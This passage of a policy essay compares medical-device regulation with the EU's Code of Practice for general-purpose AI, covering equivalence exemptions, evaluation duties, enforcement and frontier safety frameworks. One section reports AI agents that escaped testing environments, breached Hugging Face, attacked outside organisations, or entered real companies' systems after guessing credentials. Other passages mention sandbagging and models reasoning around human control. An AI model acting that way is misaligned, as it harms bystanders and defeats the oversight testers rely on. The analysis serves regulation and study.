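The weakness is partly that small differences can add up. Device B can be nearly the same as A, and C nearly the same as B, without C being nearly the same as A. After enough steps, the evidence about A may be of little use in judging the device on sale. In this case the evidence about some of the earliest devices was also bad, and a comparison based only on resemblance has no place to record this.

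The US Institute of Medicine, which reviewed the 510(k) process at the FDA's request, concluded in 2011 that equivalence to an earlier device could not show that a new one was safe and effective. It recommended replacing the process with one that checked devices both before and after sale. But it did not conclude that the devices already on the market were unsafe, and the FDA kept 510(k). Since 2016 the FDA has required makers of metal-on-metal total hips to go through full approval instead.

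There is a reasonable case for approving devices because they resemble earlier ones. Thousands of devices a year go through 510(k), and most are small variations on familiar products. If every new size of bone screw needed a clinical trial, patients would wait longer for improvements, and makers might leave known faults alone, as the developers of OpenSSL did. The danger is mainly in long chains of approvals, each based on the last, and in approvals based on faulty devices. Kadakia and colleagues found in 2023 that devices based on a predecessor with a serious recall were roughly six times as likely to have one themselves, though part of that difference may be because some types of device are riskier than others.

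### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) contains the same kind of rule. A company can compare a new model with a "safe reference model" and claim lighter treatment if the new one is "similarly safe or safer" on a particular risk.

To claim this for cyber attacks, for example, a company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could contribute to one. The model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on lightweight benchmarks that are at least state of the art. The company must also know of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could materially raise the risk. It may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk.

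The company then doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release, give outside researchers free access to the model afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model is similarly safe for every risk the company has identified, it can also skip the six-monthly updates to the AI Office. The exemption mostly removes outside checks. It is much narrower than 510(k) because the company still has to run its own evaluations.

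A model that was on sale before the Code appeared in July 2025 can be a reference without having gone through the Code's full risk assessment, much like the devices from before 1976. A later model can be a reference if it has completed that assessment, its risks are acceptable and the AI Office has received its report. In both cases the company must have enough information about the model and no other reason to think it dangerous. The appendix does not prevent a model that received lighter treatment from becoming the reference for the next one.

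Small differences could therefore add up. Take the invented ten-step attack on an office network, and suppose that a light benchmark tests only single steps because the whole attack is expensive to run. Each new model does two percentage points better than the last. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the attack grows like this:

| Model | Single steps | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|
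| Original reference | 80% | 11% |
| First successor | 82% | 14% |
| Second | 84% | 17% |
| Third | 86% | 22% |
| Fourth | 88% | 28% |
| Fifth | 90% | 35% |

A company that compares each model only with the one before it will see a two-point gain each time and may honestly call it minor. But the fifth successor completes the attack about three times as often as the original reference model, and outsiders may not have tested any of the models in between.

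The company may not detect the gain. If two models each score around 80% on a 200-question benchmark and answer independently, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 8 points at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 3,000 questions. If companies are allowed to choose short benchmarks, a noisy test could make an exemption easier to get.

Several conditions in the Code work against this. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error, so a company with a noisy benchmark should need a score clearly below the reference. The company must also explain in its report to the AI Office how the model meets every criterion. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or complete everything it had skipped. The American rule is weaker on this last point, because a maker's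 voluntary recall of a device does not normally stop others from using it as a basis for comparison.

The most important limit is that the company must separately decide whether each model's risk is acceptable, using capability tiers it defined in advance. A chain of tiny increases would eventually reach the next tier. But the company sets the tiers itself, and if they are far apart, capabilities could grow a lot before reaching one.

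New flagship models usually do much better than their predecessors, so few of them should qualify for the exemption. It suits smaller models and frequent updates, where it saves money and lets a company release a safety fix without waiting for outside evaluators. The AI Office could keep most of this benefit by asking companies to compare each model with the last one that outside evaluators tested. In the invented example, the first successor might still qualify, but the fifth would be ten points above the last tested model and almost certainly would not qualify.

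### The wrong silicone

The ASR's wear test left out a condition found in ordinary use. For the breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), test conditions mattered less than whether the assessor was looking at the real product. PIP's documents described a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone that it mixed itself.

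The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's quality system and its design file. Between 1998 and 2008 it inspected the company's premises eight times. It announced every visit in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland did not order tests of finished implants or examine the purchasing records, which might have shown that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel.

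French inspectors uncovered PIP's fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had received its implants. A British review in 2012 found that they were two to six times as likely to rupture as other makes, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, and her case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In February 2017 the court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or look through a maker's business records. It had to take all necessary steps only if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. But an assessor who doesn't make these checks is unlikely to find such evidence. The court left it to national law whether patients could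 claim damages, and a Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The EU had already begun to change the procedure in 2013, when the Commission recommended unannounced audits at least once every three years. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, in application since May 2021, makes them compulsory but requires only one every five years. During the audit, the notified body must test a sample of the devices, or a sample from the production line, and compare it with the technical file. At the minimum frequency, an assessor might have visited PIP unannounced only once or twice during the fraud, but even one such visit could have been more useful than the eight announced ones.

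An AI company could likewise sell a different version of a model from the one evaluators tested, whether through fraud or a routine update, and an assessor who reads only the evaluation report could not tell. Comparing the tested version with the one customers use takes little knowledge of hacking or biology, so it is one of the easier checks to require by law.

### When a standard widens the search

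Both cases make written requirements look worse than they are. In the late 1950s, before any standard wear test for hips existed, the British surgeon John Charnley gave about 300 patients hip sockets made of Teflon. Teflon slides easily, but the sockets wore out within a few years, and he had to operate on many patients again. He then began testing materials on a wear machine and found that a type of polyethylene lasted far longer. Surgeons still use improved versions of it.

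Charnley learned from his own patients to test for wear. Once a standard test exists, every maker can apply that lesson, and a regulator can ask a careless maker why it skipped the test. Similarly, some laboratories tested hips with steeply angled cups before 2018 out of curiosity or caution, and now an ordinary maker that follows the full ISO series will do so routinely.

Sometimes careful manufacturers have already solved a problem, and the others need a rule to make them follow. In the 1980s and 1990s, several children died in American hospitals after someone mistakenly plugged the bare metal pins of their heart monitor wires into a power cord. Safer connectors were available, and the FDA had warned hospitals, but the old ones stayed in use. In 1997 the FDA issued a mandatory standard requiring that the pins be unable to touch a live contact. An inspector can check this in seconds with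 little ingenuity, so little is lost by making it a written test.

The same argument applies to AI companies. Some might test carefully for help with cyber attacks, because their business customers worry about it, but neglect manipulation, because those customers don't. Samwald and colleagues name four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. A short compulsory list therefore makes some companies test for more risks than they otherwise would, and it reduces coverage only if a company stops testing for risks that aren't on it.

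### Looking for hazards that nobody has listed

Medical device regulators try to prevent this with ISO 14971, a risk management standard first published in 2000 that doesn't prescribe tests. The maker describes what the device is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it, then lists the ways it could cause harm, including through normal use, faults and mistakes. For each one, the maker estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk.

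If a risk is too high, the device's maker should first try to remove it by changing the design, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training. The maker must also check that these measures work and don't create new hazards, and weigh the remaining risk as a whole. After the device goes on sale, the maker must collect information about problems and revise the risk analysis.

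A maker using this process should have asked what would happen if a surgeon placed the cup of a metal hip too steeply, because surgeons were known to vary in how they placed it and the consequences could be serious. The maker could then have designed a deeper cup, tested steep angles, or both, without waiting for ISO 14242-4. European law already required makers to analyse risks when DePuy launched the ASR, but this did not keep the hip off the market. If a maker considers a hazard unlikely, it can record that opinion, and an assessor will find the file complete.

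There is little evidence that the process works. An FDA study of recalls between 1983 and 1989 attributed about 44% of the quality problems to design faults, which better controls during development might have prevented. This shows that there were many faults to find, but not that the process finds them. The FDA later made design controls compulsory, including risk analysis where appropriate.

The record of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream, is less encouraging. Between 2005 and 2009, when ISO 14971 was already well established, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with these pumps, and makers issued 87 recalls. Many of the problems involved software errors, confusing controls or broken parts, all of which a risk analysis should consider. A report doesn't prove the pump was at fault, and nobody knows how many problems there would have been without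 the standard. Coglianese and Crum's evidence from factories and food companies is stronger, because it compares places or periods with and without planning duties.

A better study would compare a sample of makers' risk files with the accidents that followed. If the files listed most of the hazards but underestimated them, regulators should challenge the estimates. If the files left the hazards out, makers need outsiders to help find them. Notified bodies could do this study because they already have access to the files. The AI Office could make the same comparison with the reports that companies send it under the Code, since these describe the risks a company identified and how it looked for them.

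Samwald and colleagues combine a list with a process in much the same way. Besides the four named risks, a company must use information about incidents and near misses to compile others its model could pose, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. It must also do some open-ended testing. The named risks give the AI Office something definite to check, but finding others depends much more on how hard the company looks.

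Even a good process standard leaves open who decides what is acceptable. When CEN and CENELEC published a European edition of ISO 14971 in 2012, they listed seven points on which following the standard might not satisfy EU law. For example, the standard let makers disregard negligible risks, while the law required them to consider every risk. The disagreement was about how much danger patients should accept, not about engineering.

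### Who decides what AI standards cover

JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is making similar choices for high-risk AI systems, and outsiders can see little of how it makes them. ETUC publishes a newsletter to widen participation in the committee, but it reminds readers that ongoing projects are confidential. By the time outsiders can comment in the public enquiry, the drafters have already decided which hazards to include. If one is missing, a reader can't tell whether the drafters rejected it or never thought of it.

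Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that AI standard-setting was unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants, and the committee's minutes and working papers.

The group relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016, in a case about building materials, the court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law. In 2024 it held that the public interest requires access to them. The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the rulings do not cover drafts and minutes. It added that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The Commission's reading of the rulings is plausible, but it gives people a right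 to see a standard only after they can no longer influence it.

Before the complaint, the European Commission pointed out in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is part of the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct, which the chair reminds everyone of at the start of each meeting. But under the same code, participants who use information from outside the official minutes must not reveal who the other participants were or whom they work for. Participants receive the minutes, but when the European Ombudsman opened her inquiry, she quoted the Commission as saying that these could not go to the general public "for both personal data protection and copyright reasons".

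Even the European Commission has trouble finding out whom the experts represent because, it says, the committee's online platform shows only which national institute appointed each person. According to a March 2025 questionnaire, more than half of the experts were independents or came from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia. This is some evidence against the charge that industry dominates. But the independents could include consultants with industry clients, and a count of members doesn't show who writes the drafts or has the time to attend every meeting.

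Some public-interest groups do have influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group, while the environmental coalition ECOS mostly seems to observe. The EU pays these groups and ETUC a little over €4 million a year in total, an amount a large AI company could spend on a few researchers. That money has to cover standards of every kind, from toys to machinery.

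Corporate Europe Observatory also suggested applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected, correctly, that this would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. The engineers who knew most about how metal hips wear, for example, often worked for or with the makers. But the objection doesn't apply to a rule that experts must disclose their employers and clients, since that would exclude nobody.

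In April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission's president that the court had not decided whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness from the standards organisations.

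The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. Two days later she published her request for more transparency. Such requests are not binding, but the Commission usually has to give reasons if it ignores them.

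The Commission may soon have a better opportunity to act because it has proposed replacing the regulation that governs European standards. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology. Parliament and the member states could use the new law to require disclosure of experts' interests. The Commission can also write "common specifications" itself if the AI standards turn out to be inadequate. That would make it directly answerable for what those specifications cover, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any.

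Publishing the full minutes of committee meetings might make experts less frank, especially those whose employers disagree with them. A more modest rule would require each committee to publish a list of the hazards it considered and left out, with its reasons but without names. The drafters of the hip test could have written that it covered a single cup angle and that nobody knew how a shallow cup would wear at 60 degrees. A surgeon who read that in 2005 could have asked DePuy for the missing results before using the ASR.

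## Whether a duty to test well can be enforced: the EU Code of Practice

A law can require companies to test well but leave the choice of tests open, which avoids locking in a fixed list of hazards. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is probably the most detailed attempt to do this for AI, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. As written, it preserves much of what a fixed test loses. It will be hard to enforce when a company tests badly but insists that it tested well, because the AI Office will have to prove otherwise.

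### How the Code leaves the tests open

Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Best practice is the set of methods that providers of the most powerful models accept as best at the time. The Code could therefore require a company to use a month-old hacking test, although the test would probably be too new to count as state of the art under the Commission's definition in its request to CEN and CENELEC.

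This duty can change without a committee vote. Suppose a university publishes a method that reveals hacking skills older tests missed. If the method materially improves the state of the art, or shows that a company's earlier results poorly predicted how its model behaves in real use, the company should update its report to the AI Office within "a reasonable amount of time". It normally has to update the report for its most capable models every six months anyway.

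At least every 12 months, each company must also review its safety framework, the written policy it follows for assessing and reducing risks. It checks whether the policy still suits the models it expects to have in the next year and whether its staff have followed it. A yearly review would be slow, since on AISI's faster trend models could handle tasks about six times as long by the next review. A serious incident or a jump in a model's abilities should therefore trigger an earlier review, but the company usually has to notice the change and admit that it matters.

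Appendix 3 of the Code requires testers to get at least as much out of a model as the people likely to misuse it could, to give it tools like those it will have in ordinary use, and to reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. Testers therefore have to update their toolkit as attackers improve, which the committee in the invented network test did not do.

But the company describes those attackers in its own risk scenarios, and a scenario about a bored teenager requires less testing effort than one about a professional gang. The Code is much more specific about people who might steal a model. Companies must plan for outsiders comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Ten people working for three months would put in about 5,000 hours, while four evaluators working for 20 business days put in 640. The comparison is rough because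 evaluators have advantages that criminals lack, such as versions of the model without safeguards. Still, the AI Office could specify misusers' strength in the same way, much as the rules for smart cards do.

Samwald and colleagues give 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, so it isn't a strict minimum. Testers also need relevant expertise, enough computing power, and engineers who can fix bugs that make a model look weaker than it is. Where appropriate, they should be able to see the model's internal activations.

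The company must normally bring in qualified independent evaluators before release, as well as doing its own tests. It may not store or analyse their questions without permission, which makes it harder to train on a secret test. After release, it must give outside evaluators free access and may not normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, and adds open-ended testing to widen coverage. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and for the limits of what a model can do, so someone who notices that a model is unusually good at attacking backup servers should have time to find out why. But the Code sets no minimum amount of open-ended testing. A rough check would be how often this testing finds anything, since a company that reports nothing unexpected about five models in a row probably isn't testing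 thoroughly.

### Ways around the full tests

Companies don't have to meet Appendix 3 every time they test. During development and after release, they may run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated benchmarks, at trigger points they choose and justify. This is sensible because nobody could run a month of expert testing on every version of a model in training. The full process is compulsory before a model goes on the market and whenever its report needs updating. The difference between light and full testing therefore matters most for models a company uses internally before release, because a light test that misses a new ability may be the only test the model gets.

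A company can also go without an outside evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator. It has to search early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty of having no outside evaluation when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company could make its search fail by offering little money, short notice or an unattractive contract. It has to justify the missing evaluation in its report, so the AI Office should ask to see the terms it offered.

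Strict rules on independence could also make it easier for a company to claim that no evaluator is qualified. In July 2026 the AI Office presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and experts from 19 organisations discussed it, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A company will struggle to make that claim if the AI Office has a list of qualified evaluators. But many of the best evaluators earn money from AI companies. If those contracts disqualify them, the list may be short and the claim more believable.

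A company can skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and a recital allows less advanced methods if they conclusively rule out a risk. A company can also refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025.

### What the AI Office would have to prove

Because the Code is voluntary, the AI Office has to base any case against a company on the AI Act. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out adversarial testing. Following the Code helps a company show that it has done this, but Samwald and colleagues note that it isn't conclusive evidence. The Commission can impose a fine under Article 101 only if it finds that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

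In a case about bad testing, the European Commission would probably need to show that better methods existed at the time, that the company's tests fell well short of them, and that the company was at least careless. It wouldn't need to show that the model had harmed anyone.

Some failures are easy to prove, such as sending no report, neither using nor looking for an outside evaluator, or missing the five-day deadline for reporting that the company's model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code also makes companies produce much of the evidence that could be used against them. They must describe how they elicited the model's abilities and what access and resources each team had, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples and for the company's reasons for choosing a method. If the records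 show that a team of two testers had three days and no hacking tools, they nearly prove that the company tested poorly.

A company that spent plenty of hours and still got the wrong result is much harder to catch. Suppose the company in the invented network test reports that its model broke in on 4 of 20 attempts. The AI Office's experts test the same version with tools that were freely available at the time, and it breaks in on 12 of 20. If the tools made no difference, luck would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. If each side had made only 10 attempts, with 2 and 6 successes, the figure would be about 17%. A regulator that can't run enough attempts may be unable to show that the gap is more than luck.

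Even a clear gap doesn't prove a breach. The company could reply that the better tools had appeared only a week before its tests ended. That reply might well succeed, and the dispute would then be about what a competent tester should have known at the time. The company could also reply that no other company was using the tools, but this is a weak defense because the state of the art in the Code goes beyond what other companies do.

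A numeric pass mark would avoid this dispute, and a judge could apply it without learning about hacking. But it would protect a company that passed only because the committee's tools were out of date. The duty to use state-of-the-art methods covers this case, though enforcing it may take years of argument.

The AI Office could shorten the argument by publishing a dated list of methods it considers state of the art. A company that used something older would have to explain why. Because the list would be guidance, the AI Office could change it quickly, and a company could still justify using a better method that wasn't on it. The list would also give careful companies some of the certainty they would otherwise want from a fixed test.

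### What counts as appropriate access

The Code requires evaluators to have "adequate" access to the model, and much of the Code depends on similar words. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, as long as it suits the purpose. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed three access levels to make "adequate" access more concrete, with each level including everything in the one before.

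| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Matching standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, written reasoning, versions without safeguards | System prompt, list of safeguards, outline of training topics | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Further training, probabilities of each token | Methods of the company's own evaluations, settings for tools | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
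| AL3 | Full access to internal activations, custom training methods | Contents of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Beyond the state of the art |

The deeper levels include much of the access that Apollo wants. They can also save time, because evaluators who can see the probability of each token the model might choose need fewer samples to estimate how often it would give a dangerous answer. Charnock and colleagues think that AL1 may suit a minor update and that companies could offer AL2 today with little risk to their secrets. AL3 is riskier, because an evaluator who can see the model's internals may be able to work out how the company built it. Evaluators could work through a controlled interface or on the company's premises to reduce this risk.

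The levels would help the AI Office because an inspector can check whether an evaluator received token probabilities much more easily than whether access was "adequate". But the levels do not always match what companies do. The Code defines best practice as what providers accept, and Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet they put 20 business days in the best-practice level, and at one point describe that period as a requirement of the Code. It would be a good requirement, but the AI Office can't yet treat a 15-day evaluation as a breach just because it is shorter than that.

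Defining the state of the art by what companies already allow also carries a risk. Charnock and colleagues put full internal access beyond the state of the art because no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model. If companies keep refusing such access, it will stay "innovative" and therefore optional. But the Code's definition refers to the forefront of research, and researchers have already used internal access to find problems in open models that ordinary questioning missed. The AI Office could reasonably argue that internal access is therefore already state of the art.

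Other vague parts of the Code are getting more detailed guidance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a checklist for dividing responsibility for risk among a company's managers. The Commission says the January workshop on embedded evaluations will also consider how to settle disputes about the scope of the evaluators' work. Companies will welcome this help, but each new checklist makes it easier to comply without thinking.

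### The AI Office's own tests

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to evaluate models itself, so it doesn't have to rely on companies' reports. The Commission can also restrict the sale of models and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office can test a model to check compliance if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks (Article 92, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*). A company that refuses access can be fined for the refusal itself (European Commission, *Article 92*).

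The detailed rules took effect on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to the hosting infrastructure as well as source code and weights, and this access may match or exceed what the company's own employees have. The Commission can also order the company to switch off logging of the tests. This partly solves the problem of keeping test questions secret on a developer's computers, since the AI Office could reuse the questions if the company obeyed.

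The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. It can still appoint someone who has had such a contract, which is useful because a tester who has never worked with a leading company may not know how to examine its models. The provider can object to an expert but doesn't choose or pay them, whereas a vendor under the Common Criteria chooses and pays its evaluator.

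If the AI Office finds a dangerous ability, it may not need to prove that the company tested badly. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission require a company to reduce a risk when the AI Office's evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can fine a company that ignores the request. This route looks more practical because it is easier to settle whether a model can help someone attack a hospital than whether its maker used a good enough test method.

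Enforcement may also be slow. Companies have at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes, and their outside lawyers and experts can see much of the Commission's file. These protections are reasonable, but a case could easily outlast the model it concerns. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each formal step can restart that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market without waiting for the process to finish if it sees a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the law.

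According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also created a whistleblower tool and appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing. The whistleblower tool may be more useful for enforcing this duty, because an employee who saw a manager cut the testing short can supply proof of negligence that no later test would reveal.

### Agents that left their tests

The first cases concern a different kind of failure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as within the test's scope (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

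OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In its first requests to leading providers, the Commission asked, among other things, whether their models ran in environments the models could not break out of.

Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or slip to January (relayed in Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 6 December 2026). The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

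It isn't clear that the AI Act covers the two incidents. Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* reproduces the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2 also excludes research and testing before that point. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think they fall outside the law. OpenAI could also point out that its incident took place before the Commission had the power to fine anyone.

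The exclusion in Article 2 may not cover these incidents. It does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the organisations that the agents hacked were real. But that limit seems to be meant for planned trials, so a court might not apply it to an accident. If the model was already on sale when the company tested it, the exclusion would not apply at all. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models that companies never release. A recital partly supports this, because it exempts purely internal use from the rules on models only if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

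Under a broad exemption, the Act would not apply if a model attacked a bystander during testing before release, even though that is when the Code requires the hardest testing with the fewest safeguards. But if every accident during testing risks a fine, companies may test more gently or report less. The best rule would probably require strict containment of the model but leave testers mostly free in what they try inside it.

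Even if the Commission wins, the cases may not show that it can enforce a duty to test well. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests were dangerous because the models escaped, whereas the duty mainly targets tests that are too easy. Stronger evidence would come from a case against a company whose safety report looked convincing until someone else tested the model.

### When the argument becomes paperwork

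In its report to the AI Office, a company must explain in detail why a model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to what engineers call a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long relied on safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, and the armed forces use them for aircraft.

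One of those aircraft was the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance plane. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. In the preceding years, BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), found that the Nimrod aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified. The safety case treated a fuel leak in the relevant part of the aircraft as improbable, although leaks were common across the fleet. QinetiQ, the independent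 adviser, supported the safety case without checking it properly.

An AI company whose last five models caused no disaster could easily assume that the sixth won't cause one either. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Under the Code, the person writing the justification works for the company that wants to sell the model, so this bias may be strong. A weak argument is also harder to spot in a long report, especially if the AI Office has only a few people to read it.

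Defenders of safety cases reply that Haddon-Cave wanted to reform them rather than abolish them. He wanted to call them "risk cases", keep them short and have the people who run the equipment write more of them. Defenders also point to the North Sea, where Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Reported oil and gas leaks later fell considerably, but other reforms came in at the same time, so nobody can say how much the safety cases contributed.

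Their best argument is that a fixed test would not have saved the Nimrod either, unless whoever wrote it had already thought of that pipe. Haddon-Cave could at least use the written safety case to trace who had made each mistake. A written argument also gives critics something to challenge. Clymer and colleagues, who proposed safety cases for advanced AI in 2024, suggested that decision-makers should also hear the case that the system is dangerous. Someone assigned to argue that Nimrods would catch fire might have asked how often they leaked.

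The AI Office could do something similar by testing a random selection of the claims in each report. Suppose a report depends on 20 claims, such as a claim that the model can't complete a certain kind of attack, and three are false. If the AI Office properly tests four claims chosen at random, it has about a 51% chance of catching at least one false one. With eight, the chance is about 81%. A company that didn't know which claims the AI Office would test would have a reason to get all of them right.

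A company whose report is long and well organized but wrong might object that the AI Office already has enough information to judge its compliance, and so has no right to test the model. The AI Office would then have to justify its spot checks as an investigation of systemic risk, which should not be difficult for the most powerful models.

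## What voluntary frontier safety frameworks show

A legal duty to test makes testing worse only if companies would have tested better without it. The best evidence of what they do without it comes from frontier safety frameworks, in which AI companies state publicly which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

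The frameworks were fully voluntary only until about the middle of 2025. The EU has asked signatories of its Code of Practice for a framework since August 2025, and California has required one since January 2026. Later revisions therefore reflect both companies' own choices and legal requirements.

### Better tests, looser promises

Even in the first year, Anthropic found that improving its tests could mean breaking its promises. The revision notes on its website (Anthropic, 2026) list where it fell short. It finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline because its teams were still improving their elicitation. It replaced some tasks named in the policy with others it thought were better. Some of its tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. An inspector who enforced the text strictly would have penalised all three, although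 the first two probably improved the testing and the third weakened it.

Anthropic then extended the deadline from three months to six. This reduced the pressure to rush, but on AISI's faster trend, the length of tasks that models can complete more than doubles in six months. Later revisions by the four companies often made a similar trade-off.

| Revision | Main change | Tests | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
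| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended security levels; added levels for deceptive models | Broader | Clearer, but only recommendations |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold and split the one for AI research | More precise | No clear loosening |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Dropped persuasion; added research on sandbagging; allowed weaker safeguards if a rival had none | Broader on loss of control, narrower on persuasion | Looser |
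| Anthropic, May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from its security standard | Unchanged | Looser |
| xAI, August 2025 | Replaced draft capability limits with limits on behaviour | Narrower | Mixed |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Added a level for harmful manipulation; extended its procedures for misalignment | Broader | Little change |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped its unilateral promise to pause | More flexible | Looser |
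| xAI, June 2026 | Named four risk areas; removed its published limits | Broader on paper | Looser |

The May 2025 change took effect eight days before Anthropic first applied the security standard to a model, Claude Opus 4. Previously, the only insiders outside the standard's scope were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders, which made the standard easier to meet.

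Under its April 2025 clause about rivals, OpenAI must announce that it is lowering its requirements and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even with these conditions, OpenAI's promise depends on another company's behaviour.

One strength of a voluntary framework is that a company can start looking for a danger before it knows what to do about it. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added levels to its framework for models that might reason their way around human control. The framework describes these levels as exploratory and sets no limit on acceptable risk for them, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). A standards committee would find it harder to add such levels, because companies would want to know what happens to a model that reaches one.

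### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates the measures Anthropic will take on its own from those the company thinks the whole industry should take, and it does not commit Anthropic to taking the industry-wide measures alone.

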